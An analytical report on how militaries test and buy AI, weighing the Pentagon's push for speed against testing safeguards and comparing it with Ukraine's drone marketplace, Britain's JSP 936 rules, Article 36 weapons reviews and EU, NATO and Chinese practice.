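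Kane and Chaudhry also argue that a military gains more from using AI widely than from having the newest model first. Much of the Pentagon's delay would remain even if it skipped tests. For example, accrediting one of its computing facilities takes six to 18 months, and a new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance.

**Delay leads to deaths** in a war, but so does fielding a faulty weapon. Suppose the drone would save four soldiers a month, so two more months of testing would lead to eight more deaths. Suppose also that a serious fault would kill 50 people before anyone corrected it, and that the tests have an 80% chance of finding such a fault. Testing would then save more lives than the delay loses only if the chance that the drone has the fault is above 20%, since 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8.

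A commander might reasonably skip the extra tests for a well-understood drone but insist on them for new recognition software. In peacetime, the delay causes deaths only if a war begins before the drone is ready, so the case for testing is much stronger. The older rules partly allowed for this with a separate pathway for urgent needs. The January strategy instead tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

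Asking officials to record the "risk of inaction" corrects a bias toward refusal. If an official refuses to approve a jammer and a drone later attacks the base, few people will trace the damage back to that refusal. But officials also need to record the risk of approving a system, and Vincent's account of the counter-drone memo mentions no matching report for an approval that goes wrong. If officials must explain every refusal but not every bad approval, they have an incentive to approve.

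**Large-scale use in the field can reveal rare faults that tests miss.** If the software mistakes one lorry in 10,000 for a tank, a test with 2,995 lorry sightings will probably miss the fault. A fleet of 1,000 drones that each see ten lorries a day would make that mistake about once a day. The January strategy therefore calls for getting AI to operators early, with feedback "within days not years".

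Every drone in the fleet runs the same software, so they all share its faults. Suppose an update raises the error rate to one lorry in 500, as version 8 did in the example of the update clause. The whole fleet would misidentify about 280 lorries in two weeks. If the Army first installed the update on only 20 drones, they would misidentify about six over the same two weeks, and the chance of at least one mistake to learn from would still be above 99%. A gradual release therefore keeps most of the benefit of field use at a small fraction of the risk, especially if operators confirm each target during the trial.

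The Army would still need someone to check what the drones had really seen. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days in Iran, but Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the Maven programme can say how many of its identifications were correct. If they are right, the Pentagon learned much less about the software's accuracy than it should have from such heavy use.

Other faults appear only in war. An enemy that discovers a paint pattern the drone can't recognise has good reason to keep it secret until fighting starts. Years of peacetime exercises might not reveal the weakness, and by the time the enemy used it, every drone in the fleet would have it.

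**The old rules suit hardware better than software**, which is the strongest premise in the case for speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a single security approval can take 12 to 18 months, so a model that changes every few months may be out of date before it is approved. The *2025 Annual Report* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's own testing office, also describes an urgent need to adapt testing to complex software and to use data from a system's whole life. GAO recommends repeated rounds of testing, including tests on digital twins, which are detailed computer models of the real weapon.

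But frequently updated software needs different checks, not fewer. Kane and Chaudhry would make security approval provisional and monitor models continuously, so that new versions could be deployed on military networks within weeks. They would keep a separate test of whether a model does its job, and would not allow it to be used in choosing targets until it had proved accurate in comparison with human analysts. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but the proposal would speed up security approval, one of the slowest steps in adoption.

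In a draft of one of the November 2025 memoranda, the Pentagon planned "accredited test pipelines" that would let programmes update a system without revalidating all of it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. This works well if engineers can change one part without affecting the others, for example when they replace the drone's radio software. But retraining a recognition model can change its answer to any picture, as when Version 8 learned to find tanks under netting and became worse at recognising lorries.

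The four premises make a good case for shortening security approvals, contract negotiations and duplicate reviews, but not for skipping tests of whether an AI system works, unless a war makes even a short delay very harmful. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the Pentagon is choosing speed and capability at the expense of reliability. That is a fair description of some of the measures, but a shorter queue for security approval, for example, need not make a drone less accurate.

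How long the military should wait for testing depends on what the AI is for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* rejects the idea that guardrails are what holds the military back, and says AI could help generate contracts in hours instead of weeks. A lawyer can correct a badly drafted contract before anyone signs it, so the Pentagon could adopt such tools quickly. The January strategy, however, sets the same 30-day goal for models that draft contracts and models that help choose targets.

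### What would show that safeguards have weakened in practice?

Removing a rule can have little effect, either because careful officials keep doing the same checks or because few people had followed the rule. GAO had already found that Pentagon AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines. To measure the effect of the new policies, researchers would need to compare what officials did before and after them.

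A list of the tests the Barrier Removal Board waives, with the reason for each waiver and any substitute precaution, would show whether the board mostly removes duplicate forms or real safeguards. The January strategy doesn't require the board to publish such a list. The Pentagon could also compare, for each frontier model, the date troops began using it with the date independent testers finished their work.

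Officials must send every refusal to the counter-drone task force, so it will soon have useful data. If refusals fell from 20 of every 100 requests before the memo to two afterwards, officials might be reviewing better systems, or they might have become afraid to refuse. If accidents per hour of use also rose, the second explanation would be more likely.

Little of this evidence is public. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its pace-setting projects and had not explained their status. They also found that the Pentagon had not set up three bodies authorised by the 2026 defence act: a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI models and a group to oversee AI governance. These failures show that the Pentagon's ability to check AI has not kept up with its plans to use it, but not that more faults have reached the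 troops.

The push also appears to have brought less speed than its supporters hoped. In a mid-2026 survey cited by Kane and Chaudhry, no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting a security approval in under six months. Officials still often repeated reviews that another part of the military had already done. The Pentagon may therefore have weakened some checks before it removed much of the delay.

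Error rates would be the most direct evidence, and the latest public figures for Maven date from 2024. In tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the software identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The Pentagon could repeat the comparison with a few hundred new pictures, which would be enough to show a gap that wide clearly. If Maven now did as well as the analysts, its use in Iran would look much less reckless, but if it still did much worse, commanders would have good reason to slow down and check its proposals more carefully.

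## How do other militaries govern AI through procurement?

Other countries also want to buy military AI faster than their old rules allowed. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom are working more closely with suppliers, fielding early versions that engineers improve later, and trying new ways to check that AI is lawful, safe and reliable.

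Goussac and Boulanin argue that such reforms can serve safety as well as speed if governments design them to. They derive three requirements from international law and the principles for military AI that governments have endorsed. A buyer should ask whether the job needs AI, be able to test a supplier's claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. A fast process can meet all three. For example, an officer who talks to companies early may learn that an ordinary sensor would do the job, though a company can also use those talks to persuade the military that it needs the company's existing products.

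The study draws on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop. It doesn't measure whether countries that buy quickly end up with less reliable AI, and Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how governments apply their principles when they speed up procurement. Ukraine and the United Kingdom are still a useful comparison, because Ukraine relies heavily on combat results while the UK has written detailed rules about evidence.

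### How Ukrainian units choose their drones

A Ukrainian brigade can order some of its drones from an online shop. *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the steps. The brigade's buyer logs in through Delta, the battlefield software, and compares specifications and stock in the Brave1 Market catalogue. A linked system, DOT-Chain Defence, manages the order and delivery, while the state procurement agency handles contracts and payment.

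Units spend either state funds or points earned in battle. A unit uploads video of a strike and receives points after verification. Destroying a tank earns 40 points and killing an infantryman earns 6, according to *How DOT-Chain Defence is changing rules of game for Ukraine’s drone industry*.

DOT-Chain Defence started in July 2025 with 12 brigades. By November 2026 it had delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items, and its catalogue listed over 1,800 products from 300 makers, according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). Mukhina (2026), writing for Euromaidan Press, puts the orders at over $2 billion. Units used to wait months, but stocked items now arrive in about eight days on average. About one in five of the drones the agency buys goes through DOT-Chain Defence.

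Some Ukrainian drones use AI for the last part of an attack. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and if jamming breaks the radio link, the software keeps tracking the target and steers the drone into it. Under Directive 3000.09 such a drone would count as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. But the software can lose a tank that drives behind trees, or switch to a wreck beside it.

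Brave1, the state body behind the catalogue, reportedly funds or lists products only after they pass a legal and ethical review. Goussac and Boulanin found few public details of how the review works. Ukraine's digital ministry said in 2024 that it didn't intend to propose rules for AI in defence, because it wanted rapid innovation.

### What the front can and cannot test

Combat results replace part of formal testing in this system. Units can reorder the drones that work and drop the others. LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026), an interview with the head of DOT-Chain Defence, reports that makers compete on price, service and speed of delivery. The procurement agency also offers advance payments to effective drone makers, according to *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

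This works well for common failures. Suppose a brigade makes 100 attacks with each of two models, and one hits 60 times and the other 40. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap that wide less than one time in 100. A busy brigade could learn which model is better within days, under real jamming and against an enemy trying to survive.

Combat results are much less informative about attacks on the wrong target. A unit earns no points for hitting a civilian lorry, so it has no incentive to upload the video. There may be no video, because the software takes over when the radio link fails, and nobody then sees the hit unless another drone is filming. Few civilians remain near the front, so a drone that confuses lorries with tanks could have an excellent record until a unit used it near a busy town.

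The record can also mislead buyers about quality. Skilled units hit more targets, earn more points and buy more drones, which makes their favourite models look better than they are. Results go out of date too, because an enemy can find a countermeasure within months. In August 2026 Brave1 began letting units order drones built to their own specifications, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine just launched a shocking system letting soldiers custom-order strike drones*. This suits units with unusual needs, but they have no record by which to judge a custom drone when it arrives.

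LB.ua reports that Ukraine's defence ministry is moving purchases to tenders decided mainly by the lowest price. This could waste what the units have learned. If a $500 drone hits 60% of the time, each hit costs about $833. A $400 drone that hits 40% of the time costs $1,000 per hit, but it would win the tender. The ministry could avoid this by comparing the cost per hit, if it recorded misses as well as hits.

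### Would the method work in peacetime?

The United States has recently copied the Ukrainian shop almost exactly for its own forces, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. An army at peace can copy the catalogue and the quick payments, but it has no daily combat to show which products work. Its units would have to choose by specifications, price and how drones perform in exercises, without knowing which countermeasures an enemy is holding back for a war.

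Ukraine also has more reason than an army at peace to accept faulty equipment. It uses cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery, so many soldiers can die if the drones arrive a month late. An army at peace gains little from getting an unreliable drone a month earlier.

A peacetime army could still let units choose their own products if a central body tested each one before it went on sale. That body could run thousands of trials, more than any single battalion can manage, and every battalion could use the results. It could also hold regular exercises where one team jams the drones and sets out decoys while lorries drive through the area. If the shop listed each product's hits, misses and wrong targets beside its price, makers would have to compete on safety too.

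### Britain's rules for dependable AI

British forces follow JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers far more than Directive 3000.09, including software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures or supports decisions, but it doesn't cover low-risk office tools. The headquarters program that lists 1,000 targets for officers to approve would therefore fall under the British rules.

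Each main organisation in Britain's Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Seventeen had done so by October 2025, including the Army and AWE, which makes the country's nuclear warheads. These officers make sure that their organisation has the right procedures and staff, but they don't test or certify AI themselves. Every year, each organisation's board must send a statement backed by auditable evidence to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

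Every use of AI gets a risk rating based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The organisation itself can approve uses rated minor or moderate. Decisions on uses rated critical go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The rating counts only the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A team that expects officers to catch the software's mistakes could therefore give a targeting program a moderate rating and avoid needing top-level approval. The US Army made the same assumption about its Patriot crews without testing it. JSP 936 says AI used to apply force merits "special attention", but the rating still determines whether a project needs top-level approval.

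The evidence begins with the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the AI is meant to work. For the tank-hunting drone, these might be daylight, open country and a range of up to two kilometres. The project must show that the AI performs well throughout those conditions, including in unusual cases, and that it behaves safely outside them. The project must also keep separate data for training, the developers' own tests and independent verification. After retraining, testers must check the AI's old abilities as well as its new ones.

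Once the AI is in use, the ministry must monitor it "at an appropriate rate". If it behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

JSP 936 sets no error rates, but it lets a project argue that AI is no riskier than the people or older technology it replaces. Maven's makers would have struggled to argue this in 2024, when human analysts were much more accurate than the software in US Army tests.

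Some of the directive's rules are not binding. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice, and considering access to a supplier's data and algorithms in contracts is only a "should". Projects that can't meet the requirements may adapt them if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

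### Do British buyers have the skills to apply them?

In April 2026 Britain opened a three-month route for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf products. Its defence ministry had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The two figures cover different kinds of purchase, so comparing them doesn't show how much time the new route saves. But buyers using it may have to judge a supplier's evidence within three months.

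In the CSIS brief, Di Cooke finds that many buyers lack the training to do this. The UK Ministry of Defence's own review, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), largely supports this finding. It describes responsible AI in the ministry as "at a formative stage" and calls the shortage of qualified staff the most significant challenge in all the senior officers' statements. Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) also found practical difficulties in applying JSP 936.

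Suppose a company reports that its software is 99% accurate. A trained buyer would ask how many of the objects in the test were hostile, because if few were, a large share of the software's alerts can be false alarms even at that accuracy. An untrained buyer might accept the figure, and the documents produced under JSP 936 would then not have made the system any safer.

The contracts have gaps too. The ministry's standard intellectual property terms cover patents, designs and technical documents, but Cooke points out that they weren't designed for training data or model weights. The terms also don't turn the duty to monitor a model into specific work that someone has to do and pay for. Cooke would add standard clauses on data rights, set aside money for monitoring and retraining, and have a neutral third party hold a copy of the model in case the supplier fails or refuses access.

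A military can make a careful purchase in three months, but only if it has paid for most of the preparation before it knows exactly what it will buy. With a secret set of test pictures, standard clauses and trained testers already in place, it could check the drone's software in a few weeks. If it had to recruit the testers and collect the pictures first, it would miss the deadline or skip the checks.

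Britain has begun some of this preparation. In November 2025 it launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which tests companies' models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Cooke wants to make it permanent, with its own budget and secure facilities. The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub, has also published a handbook that indicates what evidence suppliers should expect to provide, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

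Goussac and Boulanin propose that governments publish acceptable error rates and testing protocols, so that companies can design for them from the start. Cooke similarly asks the Defence AI Centre to publish the minimum assurance for each level of risk.

Cooke proposes a quick check for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same conditions, and fuller testing for a new design or a new kind of mission. Even the quick check should include a fixed set of lorry pictures, because version 8 of the drone's software was a routine update and became worse at recognising lorries.

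### What Article 36 adds at the point of purchase

Ukraine and the United Kingdom are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges them to review the legality of new weapons. Goussac and Boulanin consider this the most direct duty that international law places on buyers of military AI. They find few others. Some treaties ban the acquisition of particular weapons, such as chemical weapons, and the UN Convention against Corruption requires public purchasing to be based on transparency, competition and objective criteria.

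The duty applies even to a state that buys a finished weapon from abroad. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises buyers not to rely on the seller's opinion that a weapon is lawful. If the British Army bought the tank-hunting drone from its American maker, a review by US lawyers wouldn't be enough, because Britain has joined treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that the United States hasn't joined, and it may plan to use the drone in different places.

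To review the drone, British lawyers would need its test results and a description of its limits. An army that signs the contract before getting them may have no right to either. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that the contract provide for further reviews as the AI changes and require suppliers to share the documents that lawyers need. The Army could also refuse to accept the drone until the review is complete, which would give the company a strong reason to cooperate.

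The duty has gaps when applied to AI. Article 36 doesn't define "new", so lawyers can disagree about whether a retrained drone needs another review. It also doesn't define "weapons, means or methods of warfare", and a program that only lists targets may not count as any of them. A contract can settle part of this in advance, for example by requiring the supplier to tell the Army's lawyers whenever an update adds a type of target.

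### The EU, NATO and China

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private companies as well as armed forces. If a police force later used a military drone's recognition software to watch traffic, the Act would apply to that use. The Act therefore sets no binding safety standard for military AI, and European armies have to write their own requirements into contracts.

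NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, but they don't specify what a contracting officer should test. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and was still developing it in November 2024, when Britain issued JSP 936. Meanwhile, NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, about six months after setting out its requirements. A shared certificate could save allies from repeating one another's tests. Until they have one, each must do its own checks. JSP 936, for example, requires British officials to satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy.

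China is also a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has the same duty to review new weapons. In 2022 its Central Military Commission introduced regulations on testing military equipment. State media described three stages: performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. On paper this resembles the American system.

China publishes nothing like the American test office's annual reports or GAO's audits, so outsiders can't tell how many trials a Chinese drone goes through, how often it fails or whether anyone can stop a programme that does badly. The Chinese military posts some of its tenders online, and researchers have used them to study which kinds of AI it wants, but the tenders don't show whether the products worked.

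This secrecy weakens the argument in Washington that cutting tests would help the United States keep up with China. China may be fielding AI faster because it tests less, or it may test thoroughly and be fast for other reasons, such as its large drone industry. It may also be fielding systems that will fail in a war. American officials may have classified evidence on this, but the public record isn't enough to tell which of these are true.
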